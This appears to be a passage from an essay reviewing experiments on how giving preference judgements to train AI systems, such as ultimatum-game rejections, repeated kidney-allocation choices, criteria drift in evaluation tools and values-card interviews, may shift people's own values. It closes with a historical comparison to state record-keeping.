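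The differences between people who resisted and people who didn't suggest where any change in a rater would appear. She is probably confident that kindness matters but much less confident about whether a particular blunt reply is unkind. Asking, choosing and labelling most clearly affect less confident judgements like the second. Any change is therefore most likely in her answers to borderline cases, where it would be what Nguyen calls application capture.

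## Experiments on how people behave when their answers train an AI system

A rater who knows that her answers will train an AI system may consider how the system will treat people, whereas someone who ranks art prints for a psychologist has little reason to report anything but her own taste. The rater's answers might then reflect what she wants the system to learn rather than how she normally judges, and she might keep judging that way after the job ends. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis have tested both possibilities with a bargaining game. Another group has tried to get people to answer the way a learning algorithm assumes they do.

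### Paying to make a machine fair

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that low offers make them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

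In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people would reject more low offers if they thought their responses were training an AI. In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online played 24 rounds as responders. Each round involved splitting $10, and the responder was offered between $1 and $6. The researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers randomly assigned 110 participants to a training group and told them their choices would train an AI that they would face in a second session. On every round, this group saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI was learning from the offer. The other 103 participants were told nothing about training.

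Very little money was at stake. The researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it, so accepting a $3 offer was worth 15 cents if that round was picked. Someone who rejected every unfair offer would have given up about five cents on average, out of total pay of roughly a dollar. Rejecting unfair offers could have made financial sense for people who expected to meet the AI again, because the bonus was due to rise to 15% in the second session, where they could earn an extra 45 cents if the AI offered $5 instead of $2.

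The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group and accepted fair ones about as often. The second experiment repeated this comparison and added a group who learned that the AI they trained would face only other participants. The paper's test statistics imply the following approximate differences from the control groups, in standard deviations.

| Group | Extra rejections of unfair offers | Extra rejections of fair offers |
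|---|---|---|
| First experiment, AI they would meet (110 people) | 0.36 | None |
| Second experiment, AI they would meet (127 people) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second experiment, AI only others would meet (107 people) | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The effect for people with the same instructions was larger in the second experiment, but the difference could be due to chance, and the two training groups in that experiment did not differ reliably. But all three comparisons found more rejections of unfair offers, and the effects are about as large as, or larger than, the effect of choosing on liking. The extra rejections of fair offers probably came from $4 offers, so participants may have taught the AI a stricter standard than the researchers used to classify the offers.

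Participants accepted offers from people and from the AI at similar rates, and the paper reports no sign that training the AI affected only their choices in rounds against it. As far as participants knew, rejecting another person's $3 offer cost that person more than twice as much as it cost them. Some were apparently willing to make a stranger worse off to train the AI to be fair.

### What happened when the training stopped

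Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments, this time also examining what people did afterwards. They invited participants to play again and told them their answers would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one the first time still rejected more unfair offers. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

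A lasting difference between groups is hard to explain as noise. It also can't be only a response to the instructions in the second session, which no longer gave anyone a reason to teach the AI. These experiments are therefore better evidence of a lasting effect than most research on ratings, which doesn't bring people back for a second session after the task's original purpose is gone.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that rejecting low offers had become habitual. That is possible, but habits usually take a lot of repetition, and the sessions in the 2023 experiments lasted about six minutes. Participants might instead have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent. Someone who had decided that a $2 offer was insulting might see no reason to accept it because the AI had stopped learning. Participants could also choose whether to return, so the comparison would be less reliable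 if those who returned from each group differed in other ways.

### Why they rejected more offers

Self-interest cannot explain the whole effect, because the effect was just as large when only other people would meet the AI. Treiman and colleagues noted that participants might still have been acting in their own interest, by training a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes a version in which participants were told that nobody in the study would encounter the AI afterwards. They still rejected more unfair offers, even though they could not expect anyone to return the favour.

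In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI responder that would later answer proposals from them or from other people. If a participant accepts $2 out of $10 and the AI learns to do the same, she can later offer it $2 and keep $8. If she teaches it to refuse anything below $4, she can keep at most $6. Accepting low offers would therefore earn her more both immediately and later, but across three experiments, people training the AI still rejected unfair offers.

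Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on intuition when they could have worked out what would earn them more money. The result is good evidence against profit-seeking, but weaker evidence about how much people thought. A participant could reason carefully about the money and still decide she would rather have a fair AI. Researchers could separate intuition from deliberation by varying how long people have to answer, or by giving some of them another task to keep in mind.

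The desire to teach a norm fits most of these results, but it is less convincing for the version where nobody would meet the AI, since there would be little point in teaching it. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool, one of the researchers, suggests in Washington University in St. Louis' account that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. Many people are annoyed by a $2 offer, and training an AI gives them a respectable reason to turn it down at a cost of a few cents. If that explanation is right, their view of fairness has not changed.

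Participants might also have wanted to look fair. This is hard to rule out because the webcam picture appeared only for the training groups and could have made them feel watched. A third group that saw the webcam picture but heard nothing about AI would have shown how much of the effect came from the picture. If people acted differently because they felt watched, the effect should weaken once the reminders disappear. It persisted in the second session, which is some evidence against this explanation, although participants still knew that researchers would see their choices.

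In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether their data would train an AI and gave some the option of reading how the AI would use the data for future participants. Most people agreed to the training, but most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

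So knowing that an AI is learning may not be enough to affect people's answers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people have to engage with the information. But participants chose whether to read it, and those who chose to read about an AI's effects on others may already have cared more about fairness. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training brings out a quick, unthinking reaction, because the people whose answers changed were those who had stopped to read.

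The remaining possibility is that training the AI changed people's values, making them care more about fair division. Such a change would make the behavior persist, but so would habit or a wish to be consistent. A simple way to distinguish these explanations would be to have participants switch roles in the ultimatum game after the training and decide how much to offer someone else. People who had come to care more about fairness should offer more, whereas a habit of pressing "reject" would not make anyone more generous.

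*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* uses the same game with a baseline measure. Participants respond to offers from a series of strangers before and after learning another person's preferences. The offers range from 10% of the money to 90%, so the researchers can also see whether people turn down splits that favour them. This helps distinguish people who dislike inequality from people who just dislike getting the smaller share, since either might reject $2. Treiman's offers stopped at $6, so her experiments provide little evidence about which of these dislikes participants were teaching the AI.

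The data rule out personal gain as the main motive. Participants may still have wanted to teach the AI, felt free to act on annoyance, or cared somewhat about appearances, and these motives could easily operate together. Habit is a reasonable description of the behavior that persisted, but the experiments do not distinguish it from a modest change in values.

### Adapting people to the algorithm

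Participants in those experiments decided for themselves what to teach, whereas in the delivery-game study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence how people answered. RLHF has to assume something about how people's values produce their choices, and when that assumption is wrong, the algorithm learns the wrong values even from sincere answers. Researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the assumption and tried to get people to answer in line with it.

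The paper mainly compares two assumptions about how people choose between stretches of driving. Under the partial return model, people prefer the stretch that earns more points. Under the regret model, they prefer the one that comes closer to the best possible play. The paper illustrates the difference with two routes for a delivery vehicle, one that earns more points and one that reflects better decisions.

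Some invented distances make the arithmetic easy to follow, with a move costing one point, a coin earning one and the goal earning fifty. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 45. Route A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up the only coin, which earns −3 + 1 = −2. The vehicle is now eight moves from the goal, and the most it can still earn is 42. Route B goes three moves towards the goal, which earns −3, and the most it can still earn is 48. The game involves no chance, so

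regret = best total from the start − (points earned + best total from where the route ends)

Route A has a regret of 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5, and route B has a regret of 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. A's partial return is one point higher, but B's regret is five points lower. The formula that reward models use predicts that 73% of people will choose A if they judge by partial return, and fewer than 1% will if they judge by regret.

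If most people choose B, a developer who assumes they judge routes by partial return will misinterpret their choices. Because they preferred the route that earned fewer points, the algorithm might infer that coins are bad or that the squares along route B are valuable in themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the more familiar example of a lottery, where winning has a higher partial return than losing, but buying a ticket was a bad decision as measured by regret.

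Without any intervention, people's choices tended to fit regret better than partial return. Partial return still appeals to developers because it is simpler to compute and much existing research relies on it. The researchers tried three ways of moving people's choices towards one model or the other, and compared each with a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
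|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity for each route | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift | No reliable shift |

Participants in the display experiment used the numbers they saw, although nobody told them to. A developer could not normally copy this method, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing the values that the developer is using RLHF to discover.

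The training was closer to what a company might give its raters. Participants learned to calculate points totals or regret, saw a worked example, practised with feedback and then judged fifty pairs of routes. The question they answered also changed to match the method, so the effect doesn't come from the lessons alone. Training for partial return made people's choices fit that model better, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them than from the untrained group. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial-return judgments. Raters can therefore follow a developer's guidelines more closely and still produce less useful data.

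The training carried over only partly to the new spaceship game. People trained in partial return kept using it, but the answers of people trained in regret fit the regret model no better than the control group's. The regret group also reported more trouble than the partial-return group with focusing and following the method, and the researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game had tired them out. The control group's answers already fit the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

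Rewording the question had the smallest effects, and asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no reliable effect. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly, and asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with". They wanted to direct attention to the points earned and the vehicle's final position, but the only significant shift was towards regret. Rewording a question may therefore change the answers in a direction the developer didn't intend.

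These results warrant some caution because the groups were small and the statistical tests compare individual judgments, not people. If ten participants judge fifty pairs each, the 500 judgments are not independent, since one unusual participant can affect fifty of them. The display experiment was larger and more convincing than the others.

### Whether the participants' values stayed the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function. In their experiments, that function was the game's scoring rule. They assumed people judged routes by this rule and used it to calculate how well each person's choices fitted each model.

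The study could not have detected a change in anyone's own values, because it did not measure them. If the training had made a participant more fond of quick rewards in general, she would have chosen more routes with high points totals, and the analysis would have counted this as closer agreement with the partial return model. The researchers considered whether the interventions had just taught people the scoring rule better, and argue that their full results rule this out. But that check concerns only what participants knew about the game, so it cannot show whether what they cared about outside it had changed.

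The scoring rule also makes it easy to separate a value from its expression, because a coin was still worth one point even if participants judged routes differently. This is harder with kindness, which has no scoring rule. If a company trains raters to judge advice by its immediate outcomes, the warm reply to the panicking speaker does well because it calms her during the conversation, while the blunt reply gets no credit for any help it might give her with her talk the next day. After a few months, a rater may still say that kindness means caring about how someone's life goes, but look only at how the person feels by the end of the chat.

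What a person looks for when she calls something kind is a large part of what she means by the word, so if that changes, it would be odd to say her value has stayed the same. Nguyen's application capture is this kind of change. An intervention that teaches people how to apply their values could therefore change those values, even if its designers only meant to improve the data.

The delivery game provides no evidence that this happened to anyone. People can follow a judging method at work without believing in it, as a dog-show judge can mark down a dog she would like to own. The distinction between the two models also matters less for ordinary chatbots than it does in the game, because most chatbot training compares single replies, and the models make similar predictions about those. It would matter more if developers asked raters to compare whole conversations.

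### Answers that are meant as lessons

Professional raters always know they are training an AI, as Treiman's training groups did, so a developer can't tell from their ratings how they would have judged with no AI in mind. If the disclosure experiments are a good guide, most ordinary users will agree to share their data without reading the explanation and carry on as normal, while a minority will read it and start answering in ways meant to teach the AI. Training a reward model on both groups' answers would treat them as the same kind of evidence.

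Treiman and colleagues regard this as a failure to obtain unbiased preferences, but people's ordinary behaviour may not reflect their values any better. Someone who accepts $2 when no AI is learning, and rejects it when one is, may believe both times that the split is unfair. When she trains the AI, she may be giving the answer she would like others to live by, which could be what a developer wants from someone rating advice for strangers. Her ordinary answer is more useful to a developer who wants to predict what people will do.

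Training an AI can also bring out worse behavior in people. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. Some users presumably held those views, while others may have enjoyed seeing what they could make a company's product say. Microsoft could not have distinguished the two groups from their messages alone.

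These experiments show that people's answers can depend on what they think the answers are for and on how they were taught to judge. The ultimatum-game experiments also show that such a change can persist after its original purpose is gone, at least when people return to the same game. It is still unknown whether the change affects the rest of their lives. Participants also had only a short time to form new standards, whereas a contractor may compare replies for months.

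## What happens when people judge repeatedly or are helped to reflect

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on longer exposure. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, making sixty choices per session for up to five sessions. Some pairs appeared repeatedly, so the researchers could check whether people's answers changed and whether the changes followed a pattern.

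### Choosing who gets the kidney

The patients differed in eight ways: number of dependent children, years of life they would gain, past drinking, violent crimes, weight, hours they could work after the transplant, time on the waiting list, and chance of rejecting the organ. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five sessions. According to the extended version of the paper by Keswani and colleagues, each session took about 22 minutes and the next began about two days later, so even people who completed all five were in the study for little more than a week.

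Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other in the easiest pairs, while four favoured each patient in the hardest. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, more often on the harder pairs.

These rates are higher than they look, because pure guessing would produce a rate of only about 34%. A person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often, so someone who tossed a coin each time a pair appeared would still match their usual answer about 66% of the time over six showings. A rate of 20% is more than half the rate for guessing. The measure also ignores the order of the answers. A participant who chose patient A five times and then patient B five times gets the same score as one who alternated, although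 only the first looks like someone who changed her mind.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because people were less consistent when a pair was difficult for them, when they weighed more characteristics and when they took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, since noise would produce it too. The researchers measured difficulty with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a choice between two patients with nearly equal scores as close to a coin toss. Such choices will often flip even if the person's values don't change.

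#### Relying on fewer characteristics

The more interesting result concerns how people chose. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and estimated how much each characteristic had counted. They then measured how widely the weight was spread, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p · ln(p), summed over the eight characteristics

Here p is a characteristic's share of the total weight. Entropy ranges from 0, when someone considers only one characteristic, to 2.08, when they weigh all eight equally. A participant who gave half the weight to years of life gained and divided the rest evenly among the other seven would have an entropy of 1.67. If the share for years of life rose to 70%, her entropy would fall to 1.19.

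Keswani and colleagues divided people into four groups, depending on whether they were above or below the median in how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and in how well the models from successive sessions agreed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Model from session to session | People | Entropy over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Stable | 147 | Fell (r = −0.23) |
| Consistent | Changing | 49 | Fell (r = −0.19) |
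| Inconsistent | Stable | 55 | No reliable change (r = −0.08) |
| Inconsistent | Changing | 153 | Stayed high |

So the people who answered consistently came to rely on fewer characteristics and gave more weight to the one that already mattered most to them. The trend was small, since a correlation of −0.23 means that session number accounts for about 5% of the variation in entropy. But it appeared within days, in people who answered questions for about twenty minutes at a time.

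#### Tired or settled

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been mentally tired and saved effort by looking only at what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should probably ignore the change. Or they may have started with a complicated approach and simplified it as they worked out what they thought. Their later answers would then be the better guide to their values.

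Ordinary tiredness fits the timing poorly because people had about two days to recover between sessions. Boredom fits better because it can carry over between sessions, as can a shortcut that someone adopted when tired and then kept. A researcher could test for both by paying some participants more in the last session or asking them to explain each choice. Participants who started using the neglected characteristics again had been saving effort, while those who defended leaving them out had probably settled on a view.

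Part of the narrowing could also be an artefact. Careless answers make a person's choices look as if they depend a little on everything, so the estimated entropy would fall if people made fewer mistakes with practice. People who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed, which would change the average in later sessions even if no individual changed. Sorting people by consistency is also likely to group together those who simplified their approach, because simplifying tends to make answers more consistent.

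The study also had no comparison group that answered sixty questions on the first day, sixty on the ninth and none in between, so it can't show that the repeated questions caused the narrowing. Some participants may have talked to their families about organ donation during the week, or just thought about it.

People who finished all five sessions also described how they had decided. The mismatch between their descriptions and their choices was largest in the two groups that answered consistently, apparently because those people used few characteristics but reported more as relevant. This resembles what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people keep describing a value the same way but apply it more narrowly. But the researchers asked for descriptions only at the end, so the mismatch may have been there from the start, since people often like to think they considered everything.

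Whatever the cause, developers have to decide which answers to use. For the group that was inconsistent in both respects, models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session also became less accurate over time. Keswani and colleagues also report that the inconsistent group's weights shifted a great deal over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But they measured the shift by adding up the changes from each session to the next, and that total can only go up. They conclude that choices alone cannot show whether people in the group were changing their minds or answering erratically.

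### When there is no preference to change

Most people probably have some opinion about who deserves a kidney, even if they have never put it into words. But raters often judge things that matter much less to them. Ghafouri and colleagues, who described the rater who gave one greeting three different scores, place raters' answers on a range from non-attitudes, which reveal nothing about a person's values, to genuine preferences. They propose treating each kind differently.

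| Kind of answer | Typical sign | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Swings where there are several reasonable ways to judge | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Scores that make no sense for the content | Fix the task or screen the raters |
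| Genuine preference | Similar answers across times and wordings | Use it for training |

In one example of an artefact, a rater gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words, presumably because the rater had not read it before giving the 47. Genuine preferences can also vary slightly when someone cares about an issue but is undecided.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest sorting answers into these kinds by checking whether people answer alike at different times, with different wording, with the options in a different order, and across questions about the same value. They tried the wording check on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI would be. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different technical terms. Across the pairs of requests that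 the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Some of that disagreement may be reasonable. In one supposedly equivalent pair, both questions are about taking apart a piece of software to find its weaknesses. One includes an assurance that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, while the other omits this and asks for detailed steps instead. A careful rater could score them differently. The check depends on the researchers being right about which differences should matter, and that is partly a question of values.

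#### How many labels flip

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking finding is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts, but they measured inconsistency without repeated ratings. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that rater's scores. By this measure, someone who condemns everything about self-harm and allows everything about privacy is consistent, while someone who judges each prompt by its details rather than its theme can count as inconsistent even if she would give exactly the same scores tomorrow.

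They then repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms contains 150 prompts, so using only the more consistent half flipped about 11% of the labels. The two counts add up to 28, or almost 19%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons.

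Labels also flip easily in panels this small. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, a panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. A comparison with a random half of the raters would show how many labels change for reasons unrelated to consistency. The finding still supports the modest conclusion that the choice of raters can decide borderline cases.

#### Creating a preference by asking

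If a rater has no preference, asking her for one can't distort it but may create one, and her second answer is some evidence of whether it did. The person who scored one greeting three different ways evidently hadn't settled on a view by giving the first score, and neither had the rater whose two scores for the reply about Kanye West were far apart. In these cases, asking the question added to the dataset but, as far as anyone can tell, didn't change the rater.

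These examples cannot show how often asking creates a preference, because the researchers selected them for disagreement. Suppose another rater gave the greeting 70 more or less at random, came to think of 70 as the right score for a polite greeting, and gave it 70 from then on. She would pass the test for a genuine preference, and by then she might have one, but she would have acquired it through rating. Consistency shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer could come from a long-held conviction or a recent habit.

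Developers could learn more by tracking how raters' consistency changes over time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 5% of items, with at least twenty other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds 500 ratings to a job of 10,000 and $250 to a budget of $5,000. If new raters were inconsistent at first and became consistent over several weeks, while people who did other work stayed inconsistent, the rating work would be the likely cause. For this comparison, each repeated item should be one the rater has seen only once before, because seeing the same item every week could itself make the rater's answers more consistent.

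### Discovering standards while grading

A rater may also have a preference she cannot state until she sees an output that violates it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check the output of language models. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes automatic tests for them, and keeps the tests that best match the user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The design relied on users already knowing what they wanted, but they found this out by grading.

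Nine professionals who build software with language models each tried the tool for up to forty minutes. In the standard task, the model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names. After seeing new kinds of bad output, five of the nine wanted to add criteria, which the tool did not allow partway through. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hash sign from "#Nike" and listed Nike as a company. The participant had to decide whether that broke the rule, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

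Nobody could expect a rule about hashtags to cover every case in advance, so this looks like ordinary refinement. In a less clear-cut case, two participants began by requiring that everything the model picked out be a proper noun. After seeing that the model often fell short, they wanted to require only that most of it be. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict. But they may also have lowered the standard to suit what the model could do, in which case the model would score better without having improved. That would be a small reflexive effect, although it concerns a technical requirement and not a value that people are likely to live by.

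One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A consistency check would count those grades in the participant's favour, even though sincere grades would have been inconsistent with the earlier ones.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs and new outputs would keep raising new problems. They compare grading to the work of courts, which never finish interpreting the law. Forty minutes is too short to test this, and the kidney study suggests that some people's criteria do settle. That may be because every imaginary patient was described by the same eight characteristics, so participants knew within a few minutes everything that could come up. Written replies, like those that chatbot raters judge every day, can go wrong in ways nobody has thought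 of.

#### Refinement or overfitting

In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its examples instead of the general pattern. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) ask whether people's criteria also overfit. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used the services of either profession. Participants read a request, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different language models and revised their criteria or added new ones.

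Some of the additions look like refinement. A dietitian read an answer that recommended diets she considered potentially harmful, and she added a criterion that the paleo diet and carb cycling should not appear. She had presumably disapproved of them all along but had not thought to mention them. Her new criterion would be useful for judging any answer about losing weight.

Other additions followed the examples more closely. After reading an answer that began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added that answers should say straight away whether a product is ideal. The dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer should be before reading the answers, but added an average of 4.2 each afterwards. The teachers wrote none about visual formatting at first, then added an average of 1.8. The new criteria from professionals, lay people and the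 language models that did the same exercise began to resemble each other, and often described features of the answers they had all just read.

Szymanski and colleagues explain the convergence as belief updating, in which people who get the same evidence revise their views in the same direction. That would be reasonable if the evidence were about what helps patients and pupils, but participants saw how three chatbots write, which is evidence mainly about chatbots. Some participants might have asked for a feature just because the answers they saw had it. Still, a dietitian who had never thought about layout might learn from a well-organised answer that layout helps.

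The study could not separate these possibilities, because everyone who worked on a request saw the same three answers. A researcher could give two random groups different answers to the same request, one set with bullet points and one in plain paragraphs. If each group then required the format it had seen, the examples would be shaping people's criteria. The groups could then swap answers, and any criterion people kept after the swap would be more likely to rest on a reason. The experiment would also need a third group that spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking without seeing any answers, since people can think of more criteria just by having more time.

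Professional standards gave some protection in these interviews, because the dietitians had written down limits for sugar and targets for fibre before they saw any answers. Someone judging whether advice is kind has no such list, so the replies she reads may have more influence on what she looks for. A company could ask raters to write down their criteria before they start, which would leave evidence of their earlier views. But writing the criteria is another form of elicitation, and could commit people to whatever they thought of first.

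### Interviews that invite people to change

Some researchers want elicitation to improve people's understanding of their own values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that people's values change productively as they meet new situations and notice what they had overlooked. They think averaging everyone's present values would discard this learning. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has a chatbot interview people and then asks them to compare the values identified in the interviews.

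Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice and considers part of living well. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, looking for a place quiet enough for a close conversation expresses a value, while checking that it is open is merely practical. Under this definition, people can use the same word for different values. For one person, honesty means noting the limits of the evidence, while for another it means noticing whether her words feel true as she says them.

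The interview begins with a difficult question someone might ask an AI system, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. The chatbot asks the participant what would be important in answering it. If the participant replies with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about meaningful choices the participant has made and what they focused on at the time. It continues until it can write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what the participant focused on.

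Participants then look at pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in a particular situation. By the researchers' definition, someone considers one value wiser than another if she no longer needs the second once she has learned to choose by the first. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else. The answers link the cards into a network called the moral graph, which developers could use to guide a model.

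Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. They report that 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Participants also said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. The values near the top often came from people with relevant experience, including women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had labelled them as experts.

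### Clarified or led

Nearly nine in ten participants felt well represented, but this doesn't show whether the interviews brought out values they already held or gave them new ones. A participant may approve of her card because it puts into words something she had always half known, or because it is well written, flattering and close enough to what she values.

Earlier experiments are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. People in the choice-blindness studies defended political opinions they had not expressed, and some still held them a week later. A values card is much more plausible than a switched answer because it comes from the participant's own conversation, and only plausible labels changed how people described themselves. Eight of the nine developers who tried EvalGen were pleasantly surprised that it suggested the criteria they wanted. One of them had expected fewer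 suggestions and, after deleting some, decided that the rest covered everything. That may have been true, but people who have just read a good list will find it hard to remember what they would have written without it.

The card's format can also push people in a particular direction. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast a rule, to follow the word of a religious leader, with values that someone of similar views might hold, such as helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Many people would be happy with that translation, but a devout participant may believe that the leader has authority over the question, not just useful life experience. If she approved the card, her approval wouldn't show whether the interview had helped her see why the rule mattered to her or had replaced it with something gentler that fits the form.

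Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their cards are hard to fake, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what it leads a person to notice. This is a good defence against slogans, since someone who has merely heard a speech about honesty will have little to say about how they practise it, but it works less well against the chatbot, which was trained on many descriptions of honest people and can supply the details.

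Their strongest evidence that participants weren't led may be that the experienced women's values did well. If participants had only picked whatever sounded best, there would be no obvious reason for experience to matter. But experienced people may have given the chatbot more vivid material, which made for better cards. The researchers could test this by having one writer rewrite all the cards in an equally vivid style before anyone compares them.

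Researchers could also test this more directly by randomly assigning people to two chatbots, one that tends to ask about duty and one that tends to ask about compassion. If similar people got different cards depending on the chatbot, the interviews would be supplying values rather than mostly uncovering ones people already held. A month later, someone who knew nothing of the first conversation could interview the participants again. A friend who had not been through the interview could also try to pick a participant's card out of a set of five. The friend would judge the card by years of watching her behave, whereas her own endorsement of the card doesn't guarantee that it matches her behavior.

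Even if she has changed, the change may be a good one, and interviews are better than ratings for judging whether it is. On most accounts of legitimate change, it matters whether she took part in directing it. Her clicks on one of two replies give almost no evidence of that, but an interview transcript shows what reasons she gave, which suggestions she turned down, and whether the words on her card came from her or from the chatbot.

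## Case histories of states that simplified people in order to govern them

Governments have been turning people into standard records for centuries, and have rarely let them reject those records the way someone can refuse to approve a values card she disagrees with. The histories of these efforts cover generations, whereas the longest experiments on raters cover weeks. But censuses weren't assigned to countries at random, and archives contain much more evidence of what people did than of what they cared about.

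*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998), the best-known account of this kind of record-keeping, argues that early modern rulers knew little about who their subjects were, what land they held or what it produced. To tax and conscript people, officials had to make society "legible" by putting it into a standard form that someone at the centre could read without a local guide. They agreed on units or codes, assigned each person or thing to one of them, and added up the results. The resulting facts were written, standardised, static and limited to what the officials needed to know, a description that also fits a dataset of pairwise comparisons well.

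Scott also makes a bolder claim, that states go on to remake society so that it fits the record. He begins with trees.

### A forest replanted to match its records

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much their forests would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot and mark every tree with a nail in one of five colours, according to its size. Each assistant started with a known number of nails of each colour, so the nails left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the wood in a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size, and a forester could use tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

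At first the foresters simplified the forest only in their tables, which left out fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and nearly all the wildlife. Then they began growing forests to fit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of one age, and often one species, in straight rows. They favoured Norway spruce, and the first crop did so well that few people tried to bring back mixed woodland.

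A spruce crop could take eighty years to mature, and the problems appeared in the second crop. A forester whom Scott quotes estimated that production eventually fell by 20 to 30 percent and said that the damage took about a century to show clearly. The first spruces had apparently been living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Foresters later put up nesting boxes for the missing birds and had schoolchildren look after ant colonies.

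Simplifying the forests may have changed the foresters' values more than the villagers'. Villagers lost grazing, food and firewood, but many went on grazing animals and taking wood illegally, which suggests that they still wanted the same things. The foresters had planted in rows to make counting and felling easier, but neatness came to be the sign of a good forest, and a guard whose section looked untidy was in trouble. This resembles Nguyen's value capture, except that it happened to the people doing the measuring. The evidence is thin, because a guard might tidy his section only to keep his job.

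### Surnames and land registers

Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. In England, most men shared a handful of first names, which made tax collection harder, so clerks added a second name and sometimes made one up. Scott thinks many people never knew what the clerk had written. They began to use these names when it benefited them. For example, once an eldest son had to show whose son he was to claim land, having his father's surname helped him.

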